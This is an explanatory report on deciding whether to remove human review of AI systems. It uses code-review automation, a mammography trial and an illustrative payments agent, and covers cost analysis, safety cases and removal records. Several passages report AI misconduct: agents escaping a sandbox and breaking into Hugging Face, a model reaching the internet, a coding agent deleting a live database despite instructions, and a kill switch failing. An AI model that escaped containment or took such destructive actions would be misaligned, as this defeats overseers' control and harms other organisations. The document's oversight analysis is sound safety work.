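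Anthropic promotes Ship with the Claude Code team's results, but that team has safeguards that a customer doesn't get by switching Ship on. Anthropic employees try new features before the public does, and the team releases them gradually and can turn them off quickly. In the announcement ITPro quotes, Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process". A customer who copies the automated approvals without the other layers has little reason to expect the same share of reverts.

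GitHub had introduced a similar option in September. Approvals by its coding assistant, Copilot, are off by default but can count toward the number a project requires, so Copilot can replace a project's only human reviewer. Administrators can control these approvals for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can limit them to certain files. A company could, for example, allow Copilot to approve documentation but not payment code. If somebody adds to a change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a person's would. GitHub's announcement includes no figures on how often Copilot approves changes it shouldn't.

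### Two radiologists or one

The strongest test of reduced human review comes from breast-cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and the clinic calls the woman back for further tests if they suspect cancer. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need only one radiologist.

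Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas.

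*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) added two years of follow-up.

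| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support and found more cancers. False alarms hardly changed, at about 1.5% of women compared with 1.4%.

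An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These cancers reveal misses that the screening can't show. If the radiologist and the software both pass a scan, the clinic records a clear result whether or not the woman has a tumour. A later cancer diagnosis comes from outside the screening process and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that the scan was wrong.

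Some interval cancers grew after the screening, so no reader could have seen them, and the total is not an exact count of misses. But the researchers assigned women at random, so such cancers should be about equally common in both groups, and any large difference in the totals would point to how the scans were read.

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. The trial is therefore good evidence that women did not lose much protection when most scans had one reader, but it doesn't establish that they gained any.

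The higher share of cancers found at screening overstates the benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of them raises this share even if no dangerous cancer is caught sooner. If all 76 additional cancers were of this kind and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, as under standard reading, the share found at screening would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. That is an extreme assumption, and many of the additional cancers were probably worth finding early, but it shows why reviewers also need to count the cancers that screening missed.

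At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so people remained involved in every decision. The trial removed the second reader and, at the same time, gave the remaining one software that scored scans and marked suspicious areas. Losing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed while the software helped catch others, and the totals show only the combined effect. The result comes from one screening programme in southern Sweden with one software product, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists or a different product would need its own evidence.

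The exchange could work because two radiologists with similar training may find the same scans hard, while software may detect different things. But the trial didn't measure whether the software and the radiologists made independent errors, and showing radiologists the software's score could cause automation bias.

### A return to human review

After the website failures described earlier, Amazon had senior engineers review AI-assisted changes. By Amazon's account, only one of those failures directly involved AI tools, so the episode doesn't show that a lack of review caused them. Amazon also added a new review by more experienced people rather than restoring an old one. The case does show that managers may turn back to human review before anyone has measured whether it would have caught the problem.

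### How the cases compare

| Case | Change in human review | What does the work now | How misses can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | No human approval for low-risk changes | Claude's reviews, fixed checks and risk classifiers | Reverts, incidents and problems that users report |
| Anthropic as a whole | Fewer human approvals outside critical code | Automated reviews | The same, and a sample that people check |
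| Intercom | No human approval for 19% of changes | Automated approval | Outages, for the faults that cause one |
| GitHub's Copilot option | One human approval fewer, if an administrator allows it | Copilot's approval | Whatever the customer tracks |
| MASAI | One radiologist instead of two for most scans | One radiologist with a risk score and marked areas | Later diagnoses in two randomly assigned groups |
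| Amazon | An added review by senior engineers | Senior engineers and the existing checks | Further failures of the website |

Only MASAI compared similar cases with and without the removed review and then checked both groups for misses. A software company such as Anthropic could do something similar by sending a random tenth of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer and comparing how many serious bugs turn up in each group over the following year. The auto mode study is closer to this kind of comparison than the revert figures are, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

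Even a randomised comparison would work less well for software, because a flaw in a program can stay hidden for years, while a growing tumour usually leads to a diagnosis eventually. Payment errors fall somewhere in between. If the payments company sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier will complain that the invoice is unpaid. If it pays the paper merchant €8,410 instead of €4,810, the merchant may say nothing, so the company has to compare its payments with the invoices to find the error.

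## How should the decision to remove a safeguard be made?

The payments company can't run a trial like MASAI before every change, but it can work through the decision in an order that exposes the likeliest mistakes:

1. Name the harms that the safeguard is there to prevent.
2. List everything the safeguard does, including work that no document mentions.
3. Measure its marginal catch.
4. Test what remains with the safeguard switched off.
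5. Weigh its cost against the losses it prevents, and compare removal with the alternatives.
6. Remove it in stages.
7. Decide in advance what would bring it back.

A person has to make the decision. Ghanem lists disabling a control among the few decisions that always belong to people, along with changing the requirements and accepting the remaining risk. The monitor can supply figures about human review, but it shouldn't determine whether human review stays.

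The decision starts with the harms because wrong payments differ in size and in whether the company can recover the money. The paper merchant can credit an overpayment of €3,600 against its next invoice, but a fraudster who receives a payment will have emptied the account. Keeping H also does some harm because suppliers wait longer for their money and the company misses early-payment discounts.

### What H does besides rejecting payments

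H's rejections are easy to count, but the decision should also consider H's other benefits. An employee may decide against inflating a friend's invoice because somebody might read it. H's rejections also give M's developers labelled examples, and that supply ends when H leaves. If ten unusual invoices arrive from one supplier in a morning, H can ask a manager to stop the whole payment run, whereas M scores one payment at a time. Reviewing invoices also keeps H in practice. Ghanem warns that taking people off routine work removes the experience that makes them useful in an emergency, and suggests scheduling regular practice without the machine's help.

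Some functions need a person however good the other safeguards are. Ghanem argues that three remain:

- **Deciding what the rules should be.** M can check a payment against the company's discount policy. If the policy itself is wrong, every safeguard that applies it will pass the wrong amount, and only the people who own the policy are entitled to change it.
- **Answering for the result.** Present rules make a person or an organisation responsible for an AI system's risks. Ghanem concedes that a country could choose otherwise, in which case somebody would have to argue the point afresh.
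- **Stopping everything.** An attacker who has compromised the models has compromised every check that runs on them, so the power to halt has to come from outside. A simple program may trigger the halt, but somebody has to set its thresholds and decide to trust it.

These functions depend more on authority than on skill, and none of them requires a person to approve individual payments. The company can therefore stop H's approvals and keep all three functions, as long as it assigns each to a named person with the time and information to do it. Payments executives seem to agree. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* reports from its interviews that a company that drops a manual approval still has to explain and support the outcome.

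The power to halt also needs testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Ghanem recommends drills that measure how long a halt takes. If the payments company needs four hours to stop its agent and the bank sends payments every hour, most of the payments will go out before the agent stops.

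### The cost calculation

Suppose human review costs $500,000 a year, or about $30 for each of the 16,700 hours, and a wrong payment loses $20,000 on average. These figures, like all the others about the company, are illustrative. Human review saves more than it costs if it stops more than 25 wrong payments a year that nothing else would have stopped.

If M is the only other safeguard, removing H lets through 33 more wrong payments, as calculated earlier. These cost $660,000, so H stays. That decision is less certain than it looks, because a count of 33 in one year is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 23 to 46.

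Now suppose that R also remains, and that R misses 20% of wrong payments independently of H and M. R stops 80% of the additional 33 wrong payments, so about 6.6 more get through, at a loss of $132,000. After this loss, the company still saves $368,000 a year by removing H, so it can remove H.

That answer depends heavily on R's independence. Because R has no rule about amounts, its 20% averages errors it usually catches with errors it never catches. If 26 of the 33 payments went to the right account with a wrong amount, R would have passed all 26. The loss would be at least $520,000, and H would stay.

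The company can look this up in its logs, which record R's verdict on each of the 33 payments. If R passed 7 of them, its true miss rate on such payments probably lies between 9% and 39%. Even a 39% miss rate would mean only 13 more wrong payments a year, costing about $260,000, so the company could still remove H.

The average loss also needs checking, because it should cover only the payments that H alone stops. Forgers probably take more trouble over large invoices, and M tends to miss those. If the average were $80,000, 6.6 payments would cost $528,000, and H would be kept.

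Deterrence is harder to price, but the company can work out how much it would have to lose to change the decision. A hard forgery gets past both M and R 12% of the time. If people learned that nobody reads the invoices and submitted about 150 more hard forgeries a year, the losses would cancel the whole saving.

The calculation should include the cost of whatever replaces H. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the monitored activity's computation. Where a law requires human review, no saving can justify removing it.

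### One payment of $5 million

Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could be very large. Suppose someone sends a forged $5 million invoice once a year, and it is as hard to recognise as the other hard ones. It would get past M and R 12% of the time, and past M, R and H 7.2% of the time. That difference of 4.8 percentage points adds $240,000 a year to the expected cost of removing H, bringing the total to $372,000. Removing H is still justified, but it saves almost two thirds less.

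If the fraudster first gets the account number changed in the vendor record, R passes the payment. The invoice then gets through 60% of the time without H and 36% of the time with H. That difference is worth $1.2 million a year, which justifies keeping H.

Keeping H would still be a bad answer to this threat, because it leaves a 36% chance each year of losing $5 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it can't rely on a reviewer who has one minute per payment. It could have somebody spend fifteen minutes on each of its 2,000 largest payments and phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. That would take 500 hours and cost about $15,000 a year, and the company would no longer need H to read the other 998,000 payments to guard against the $5 million invoice.

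### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Ghanem uses five properties of an action to decide how far a company may automate it. He developed them for software security, but they also give a reasonable idea of how much evidence a removal needs. Here they are for two payments at opposite ends of the range:

| | $900 to a supplier of ten years' standing | $400,000 to an account that changed last week |
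|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how bad is an error? | Small | Severe |
| Reversibility: can somebody undo it in time? | Usually, through the next invoice | Rarely |
| Time pressure: is there time for a competent review? | Yes, weeks | Yes, although a fraudster will claim otherwise |
| Verifiability: does an independent check exist? | Yes, R and an old record | Not in the files, since the record itself is in doubt |
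| Exposure to attack: can an adversary shape the inputs? | Hardly | Yes |

Ghanem would allow full autonomy only where harm is small, the action can be undone quickly and automatically, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence over the inputs. An action that fails just one of these conditions can run within limits set by an accountable person, with sampled audits. If harm is severe or permanent and there is time to review the action properly, a person should approve it first. Where no independent check exists and the stakes or the exposure are high, the model should only advise.

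The $900 payment fails at most one condition, and only because undoing it isn't automatic. A year of logs and a few hundred planted errors would probably be enough to justify dropping H's approval. The company probably couldn't afford a test that would justify relying on M for the $400,000 payment. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to each organisation, so two companies could apply his rule to the same payment and reach different answers.

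He considers reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". He describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Restoring the data from a stored snapshot greatly reduced the harm.

Time pressure can count in favour of removal. If a stolen login is sending payments every few seconds, a program has to freeze the account at once, because the payments would continue during a human review. Ghanem proposes that a person decide in advance which actions the machine may take at speed, all of them reversible. An account frozen by mistake can then be restored, with perhaps an afternoon's inconvenience to its owner.

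### Alternatives to removal

A company that asks only whether to keep or dismiss H will overlook cheaper ways to get most of the protection. The table compares several options when M is the only other safeguard.

| | Yearly cost of the check | Wrong payments that go out | Check plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H reviews everything | $500,000 | 36 | $1.22 million |
| No human review | $0 | 69 | $1.38 million |
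| H reviews a random tenth | $50,000 | 66 | $1.36 million |
| H reviews 50,000 selected payments | $100,000 | 47 | $1.05 million |
| Payments wait three days | $40,000 | 46 | $0.96 million |

Reviewing a random tenth of cases gives a tenth of the protection of full review for a tenth of the work. It is mainly useful for measuring how often M is wrong, because it is the only part of the process that measures this on cases M did not select.

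The fourth row assumes that fixed rules, such as flagging a new account or an unusually large amount, select 50,000 payments that include 60 of the 100 hard ones. H spends four minutes on each payment instead of one, which raises the share of hard payments it catches after M has missed them from 40% to 60%. This beats full review at a fifth of the cost, but only if the rules select enough of the hard payments. If the 50,000 included only 20 hard ones, H would stop about 7 wrong payments and the total would rise to $1.34 million.

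When payments are delayed, the company tells the supplier what it is about to pay and into which account, then waits three days. The figures are based on the assumption that suppliers object in time to a third of the wrong payments. A supplier knows what it billed, so whether it objects has little to do with how convincing the invoice looked to M. This safeguard fails if a fraudster has changed the supplier's contact details, because the fraudster will receive the notice and keep quiet.

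The company can also narrow what the agent may do, for instance by letting it pay at most $50,000, and only into accounts that haven't changed for 90 days. Employees handle everything else. The executives whom PYMNTS interviewed describe a similar arrangement, in which people set the limits and payments go back to an employee because of their size, unfamiliar activity or conflicting information. All four work for firms in the payments industry, so their agreement shows what such firms expect to do but is little evidence of how well it works. Ghanem would rather widen such limits step by step than have reviewers keep approving every payment but spend less time on each. Somebody then has to make and defend the decision to widen them each time.

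R changes the ranking because, with R in place, reviewing the 50,000 selected payments costs $100,000 and prevents an average of only about $86,000 in losses. The company might still pay for that review as insurance against losses from the rare large payments among them.

### Why agreement with the old reviewer proves little

Suppose the company wants to replace H with a second monitor, so it runs the new monitor in shadow mode for several months while H continues to decide. The rate at which the new monitor agrees with H is almost useless as a summary of the trial, even though it is the obvious figure to report.

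A program that approved every payment would agree with H on about 99.9% of them, because about 99.9% are correct. Measuring agreement only on the 1,000 wrong payments is better, but it can still mislead. A new monitor that is a second copy of M would agree with H on 934 of the 1,000, the 898 that both catch and the 36 that both miss. It would still add nothing, because it would miss the same 69 payments as M.

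Judging a monitor by how often it agrees with H also penalizes one that is better than H. A monitor that caught all 1,000 wrong payments would disagree with H on 69 of them and be right each time. A monitor trained on H's past decisions might agree more often because it had learned to repeat H's mistakes. Somebody therefore has to investigate the disagreements. To find mistakes that everyone makes, they also need to plant payments with known answers.

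If the company plans to remove H without a replacement, it can first replay last year's payments without H's verdicts and count what M and R would have let through. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes using a replay to test new safeguards. A model for long tasks had failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

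OpenAI later also replayed the July attack in which, during a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

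A replay of this kind tests the safeguards on failures that their designers had already studied, so it probably overstates how well they work. A case from September is better evidence because the failure was new. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. But this is one case, and a breach that the monitoring missed might have gone unnoticed.

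A replay also can't show how people and programs will behave once H is removed. M's operators may have set its threshold high because they trusted H to catch what M missed. To find out, the company has to switch H off for some real payments.

### Removal in stages

The company could begin by removing H from a random 5% of payments for three months. Random selection lets it compare these payments with the other 95%. If nothing goes wrong, it could extend the change to a quarter of payments, then to all payments except large ones and those to recently changed accounts.

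If the first stage produces no additional losses, the company will have learned almost nothing about missed errors. Five per cent of payments over three months is about one eightieth of a year's total. Removing H from those payments would let through, on average, about 0.08 additional wrong payments if R works as hoped, and only 0.4 if R catches none of the errors that M misses. In either case, the company will most likely see no additional losses.

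The first stage is still useful, because it limits the damage from a bad decision and exposes practical faults, such as a queue of held payments that nobody reads any more. The company has to plant errors to get evidence about misses, and it can send as many as it likes through the 5%.

### What would bring H back?

The company should write down the conditions for restoring H before it removes H, because afterwards the manager who claimed the saving will find it easy to explain away each loss. For example, the company could restore H whenever it finds at least eight wrong payments in a quarter. If M and R work independently, about 14 wrong payments a year would go out without H, or 3.5 a quarter, and chance alone would trigger the condition about once in forty quarters. If R instead passes 79% of what M misses, as it might when most of those payments have wrong amounts, the company would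 reach eight in about 96% of quarters.

These odds apply only if the company finds every wrong payment, including overpayments that suppliers never mention. Other conditions don't depend on counting wrong payments: M catches clearly fewer of the reserved test payments after an update, R stops running for a day, or a single loss exceeds $250,000.

The company also needs a rule for ambiguous events. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The payments company could similarly restore H's review if a wrong payment passes both M and R and nobody can explain why within two days.

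None of this helps if the company can't restore human review. Hiring and training ten reviewers takes months. A company that keeps two or three people reviewing large payments has someone who can train the new reviewers, and it can put the agent on a low daily limit until they are ready.

### Safety cases

An outsider might reasonably want to see the argument for removing a safeguard, and its evidence, in one document. Safety-critical industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. That definition doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, so a safety case should also name that person.

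A safety case for removing H from ordinary payments might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| M and R stop most of what H stopped | R's verdicts on the 33 payments, and planted errors | Most of the 33 turn out to have wrong amounts |
| No single cause disables both M and R | A list of everyone and everything that can alter M's threshold or the vendor record | The agent can ask another agent to edit the record |
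| The company can bear the largest possible loss | The account's daily limit, and review of the largest payments | One employee can lift the limit alone |
| The company will notice if it is wrong | Monthly comparison of payments with invoices | The comparison uses amounts that the agent filled in |

The last column is the most useful part, because it tells a sceptical reader where to look.

Developers of the most capable models have begun to adopt safety cases for training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run that trains a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for what it does. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear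 power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

The documentation covers how the developer discourages bad behaviour in training, contains the model, and monitors it. The rules about people are more relevant to removing safeguards. According to 卜's news report on the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team has to look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent that the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The developer also needs a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new finding undermines the case.

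The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only this stage of training, not the deployment of finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from there to customers. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This argument again depends on independence, so a safety case that relies on it has to show that the layers don't fail together.

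thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known risks covers only the risks that somebody has thought of. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Both points apply to the payments company. If the finance director proposes the removal, approves it and receives a bonus for the saving, a written dissent may be the only chance anybody has to object.

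### Who has to prove what?

After all these steps the evidence may still be inconclusive, and the company has to decide anyway. Some people would keep a safeguard until somebody has shown that removing it is safe. Tom's Hardware reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge, with far less redundancy than nuclear engineers or aircraft builders would accept. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, at least for the most capable models. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would base the limits partly on a measure that OpenAI calculates with internal code, so outsiders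 can't verify the company's figures.

The people who want to remove a safeguard tend to be the ones with a deadline. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's executives about inadequate monitoring during tests, months before its models attacked other organisations. The executives ignored them to meet release dates. The same emails might have delayed a release if the burden had been on the executives to prove safety rather than on the employees to prove danger.

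The opposing view is that weak review is itself harmful, so keeping it isn't a neutral default. Ghanem argues that a reviewer without the competence, time or information to judge an action "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". Counting it anyway gives false assurance. At the payments company, M's operators may tolerate a high threshold because they rely on H, and H may in turn approve quickly because of M.

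Weak review can also block better protection by using up the money and patience for it. R stops 55 of the 69 wrong payments that M misses, compared with H's 33. If the company spends $500,000 a year on H and therefore never gets around to repairing an outdated vendor record, H is costing it the better safeguard. Anthropic's test of command approval is an actual example, since a rule that kept human approval until somebody had proved removal safe would have kept a reviewer who caught 14% of dangerous commands in place of a monitor that caught 89%. (A company could have run both, but then people would have gone on answering every prompt for the sake of six more catches.)

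Ghanem also predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions within firm limits catches more errors than approving each one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis, and it is unlikely to hold for a purely random sample. Even a perfect auditor who checks a tenth of payments finds only a tenth of the errors, less than the 13.6% that Anthropic's inattentive testers caught. Auditing can do better than approving each action if the limits prevent most of the harm, the sample concentrates on risky cases, or each error found leads to a fix that prevents others.

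The cost calculation suggests that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. If the company removes H, it gains $368,000 a year if R is independent and loses $160,000 if R catches none of the 33 payments. Counting only ordinary losses, removal is the better choice if the chance that R is independent exceeds about 30%. Waiting for 95% confidence would waste money every year the company spent gathering evidence.

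If a $5 million loss is possible, the same reasoning favours caution, because one mistake could cost more than the company would save in a decade. thezvi makes a similar distinction for accidents during AI training. He would accept some damage if it stayed well within what the developer could pay and the developer did pay, but he considers unlimited damage very different. The payments company is in the first case when it overpays the paper merchant with its own money. If it removes a check that protects other people, such as one that keeps suppliers' bank details from leaking, the suppliers bear the loss while the company keeps the savings. The company should then have to show the suppliers that the removal is safe.

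## How should a removal be recorded, and what does the law require?

A year after the payments company stops H's approvals, M may run on a different model and the finance director who made the decision may have left. Her successor can judge whether the decision is still justified only if someone wrote down what it depended on. Chemical plants have had a rule about such records for decades.

### Management of change

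American plants that handle large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals have to follow OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from 1992. (OSHA is the federal regulator for workplace safety.) A plant needs written procedures for changing its chemicals, technology, equipment or ways of working. Under those procedures, somebody has to settle five points before each change:

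- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- which operating procedures have to change with it
- the time period it needs
- who has to authorise it

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before it restarts, and update its documents. Engineers call the whole process management of change.

The timing matters because a plant's hazard analysis has to cover how its controls relate to one another and what happens if they fail. An engineer who removes an alarm may not know that a colleague counted on it when approving a smaller relief valve. If the engineer has to work out the effect on safety beforehand, they have a good chance of discovering this while the alarm is still in place. The time period matters because a plant might accept a bypass for a weekend but not permanently.

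The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump with the same rated flow and pressure. M's vendor may describe a new model version in the same way, but no specification lists the wrong payments that M has to catch. The company could write a partial specification, for instance that M must catch at least 180 of the 200 reserved test payments. But a version that passes may still miss different payments from the old one, so the evidence about M's overlap with R no longer applies, and every new version counts as a change.

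Staffing changes can count too. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a page by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions need this analysis. Contra Costa Health, a county health department in California, warns in its guidance that such changes can unintentionally make safety worse, and says that procedures for assessing them are less developed than those for equipment. Giving H's reviewers twice as many payments to check would be a change of this kind, even though H would stay on the list of safeguards.

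### A removal record

A removal record is a written account of which safeguard a company removed, why, who decided, and what must remain in place. OSHA's five points cover much of this. For an AI system, the record also needs exact versions and an expiry date, because a vendor can change a model without the company doing anything.

Here is a record for the payments company. All names of versions, dates and figures are illustrative.

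| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard removed | H's approval of each payment before it goes out. A clerk will phone suppliers about the 2,000 largest payments. |
| H's other functions | Stopping a whole payment run: now the duty manager. Labelled errors for M's developers: now from monthly audits. Deterring inflated invoices: no replacement. |
| Reason | Review costs $500,000 a year. The company expects about $140,000 in additional losses without it. |
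| Marginal catch | Last year H stopped 33 wrong payments that M had passed. R passed 7 of those 33. |
| Safeguards relied on | M and R, with the account's daily limit as a cap on losses |
| Evidence of independence | R's 7 misses out of 33 are close to its overall rate of 20%. No account or agent can alter both M's threshold and the vendor record. Untested: fraud that starts with a change to the vendor record. |
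| Versions | Agent 2.8; M on model 4.2 with prompt 17 and threshold 0.5; R's rules of 3 November |
| Approver | Finance director, 1 February 2027 |
| Dissent | The head of accounts payable expects more inflated invoices once nobody reads them. The director accepts the risk and has ordered monthly comparisons with purchase orders. |
| Expiry | 1 February 2028, or any change to the agent, M, R or access to the vendor record |
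| Conditions for restoring H | Eight wrong payments in a quarter, M missing more than 25 of the 200 test payments, R down for a day, or one loss above $250,000 |
| Who can restore H | The head of accounts payable, without the director's consent |

The untested fraud and the dissent are worth recording because they show a later reader where the argument is weakest. If a fraudster changes the vendor record, the removal record will show that the tests did not cover this.

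The power to restore H belongs to the person who objected to its removal, not the director who approved it, because the director may have promised somebody the savings. The objector might restore H unnecessarily. That would cost about $10,000 a week in review, but the company can stop the review again as soon as it has looked into the matter.

An expiry date achieves little if nothing happens when it passes. Since H's reviewers can't return immediately, the agent's account could drop to a low daily limit until somebody renews the record with new evidence, which gives the company a reason to renew it quickly.

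People are likely to click through the form as they do permission prompts, copying last month's answers, if the company demands a full record for every small adjustment. The company could instead ask for one line when a change affects only the wording of reminder e-mails, and for the full record when it affects a safeguard that can stop money from leaving.

### Two removals that each look safe

Suppose R now keeps holding legitimate payments because the vendor record is out of date. The payments manager proposes to switch R off and points out that M catches 93% of wrong payments. H went because M and R remained, and R is to go because M is reliable. Each argument sounds reasonable alone. The illustrative totals show what they do together:

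| Safeguards in place | Wrong payments that go out in a year |
|---|---|
| H, M and R | 7 |
| M and R | 14 |
| H and M | 36 |
| M | 69 |

Starting from all three safeguards, removing H alone lets 7 more wrong payments through, and removing R alone lets 29 more through. Removing both lets 62 more through, which is 26 more than the sum of those figures (36). These 26 are payments that M misses but H and R would each stop. They are not counted in the marginal catch of H or R, because each is measured with the other safeguard still in place.

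Switching off R would also make H worth reinstating, because H's review would again save more than it costs. But the manager who wants to fix a problem with R has no particular reason to think about a reviewer who left a year ago.

A register solves this if it links each removal record to the safeguards that the record relies on. It would work like this:

1. The manager enters the proposal to switch off R.
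2. A search for R finds the record of H's removal, which lists R among the safeguards relied on.
3. The owner of that record recalculates H's marginal catch without R and gets 33 instead of 7.
4. The company decides about H and R together. It may find that repairing the vendor record is cheaper than losing R or rehiring H.

The links must include whatever the safeguards depend on. If a removal's entry links to R but not to the vendor record, the search will find nothing when somebody lets the agent send requests to an assistant that can edit supplier accounts. The register should also include partial removals, such as raising M's alert threshold or exempting one supplier from R.

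Each new entry should also compare the result with the original 7 wrong payments a year. Ten successive changes that each raise the total by 10% would look minor individually, but together they would multiply it by 2.6.

A spreadsheet would be enough for a small company, provided people search it before they change anything. A fixed check that blocks any edit to R's settings without an approved record number is safer. Anyone who can bypass that check then belongs on the list of people who can disable R.

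OSHA requires plants to revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years and keep them for the life of the process. Five years would be far too long for a model that the vendor may replace within months. The retention rule fits better, because the company needs its reasons for removing H for as long as it operates without H.

### Removals without a decision

Some removals happen without a decision and go unrecorded, so the company has to search for them. A program can compare the live model versions, prompts, thresholds, exceptions and permission modes with the register every night. It can't detect that a reviewer has stopped reading, so the company can also track H's catch rate on planted errors and look for a sudden drop in the time H spends on each payment.

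If a review step or monitor was removed without anyone deciding to remove it, the record should state when the removal began, when somebody noticed, what caused it, and what passed through unchecked in between. The approver's field should read "nobody", because adding a manager's name afterwards would falsely suggest that someone had weighed the evidence. A named person then has a few days to reverse the change or approve it with a complete record.

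For example, a small software firm might have a Claude Code team plan and engineers who never chose a permission mode. When Anthropic changed the default on 14 August 2026, commands in their new sessions would have started running without human approval. If the firm noticed on 4 September, it would record the vendor's change of default as the cause and three weeks of unreviewed commands as the exposure. It might then approve auto mode for most projects and restore manual approval for its live systems.

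A model upgrade leaves fewer traces. Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind M on 3 March and the payments company notices on 24 March. The agent proposed about 58,000 payments in those 21 days, of which about 58 were wrong. The company can run the new version on its 200 reserved payments on 24 March. If the new version misses many more than the usual 14, somebody should recheck the 58,000, starting with the largest. The company has to record the upgrade whatever the result.

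### Removal records and approval logs

A log of individual approvals can't replace this record. Suppose $40,000 goes to a fraudster in June. The log shows that M scored the payment 0.2, R found a matching account number, and the money left at 14:03 with no human verdict. An investigator can use this to reconstruct how the payment got past M and R.

The investigator can't tell from the log why the human verdict is missing. H may have been ill, a software fault may have skipped H, or the company may have ended human review. The investigator can find out from the removal record, and can also use it to work out what the director knew when she approved the removal, who objected, and whether the company should already have restored H. But the record covers a whole class of payments and contains nothing about this one, so the investigator needs the log too. It helps if every log entry includes the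 number of the removal record in force at the time.

Similarly, Anthropic's logs of the reasoning behind its automated approvals can show why Claude approved a particular change, but not why people stopped approving changes of that kind.

Near misses are worth investigating too. OSHA requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. If a bank happens to reject a fraudulent payment that M and R both passed, the company loses nothing but learns of a joint miss that it could not have found in any log.

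### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says companies that reach this conclusion should write down why, because few have an approved decision they could defend.

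The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Once they apply, three articles will matter most for removals.

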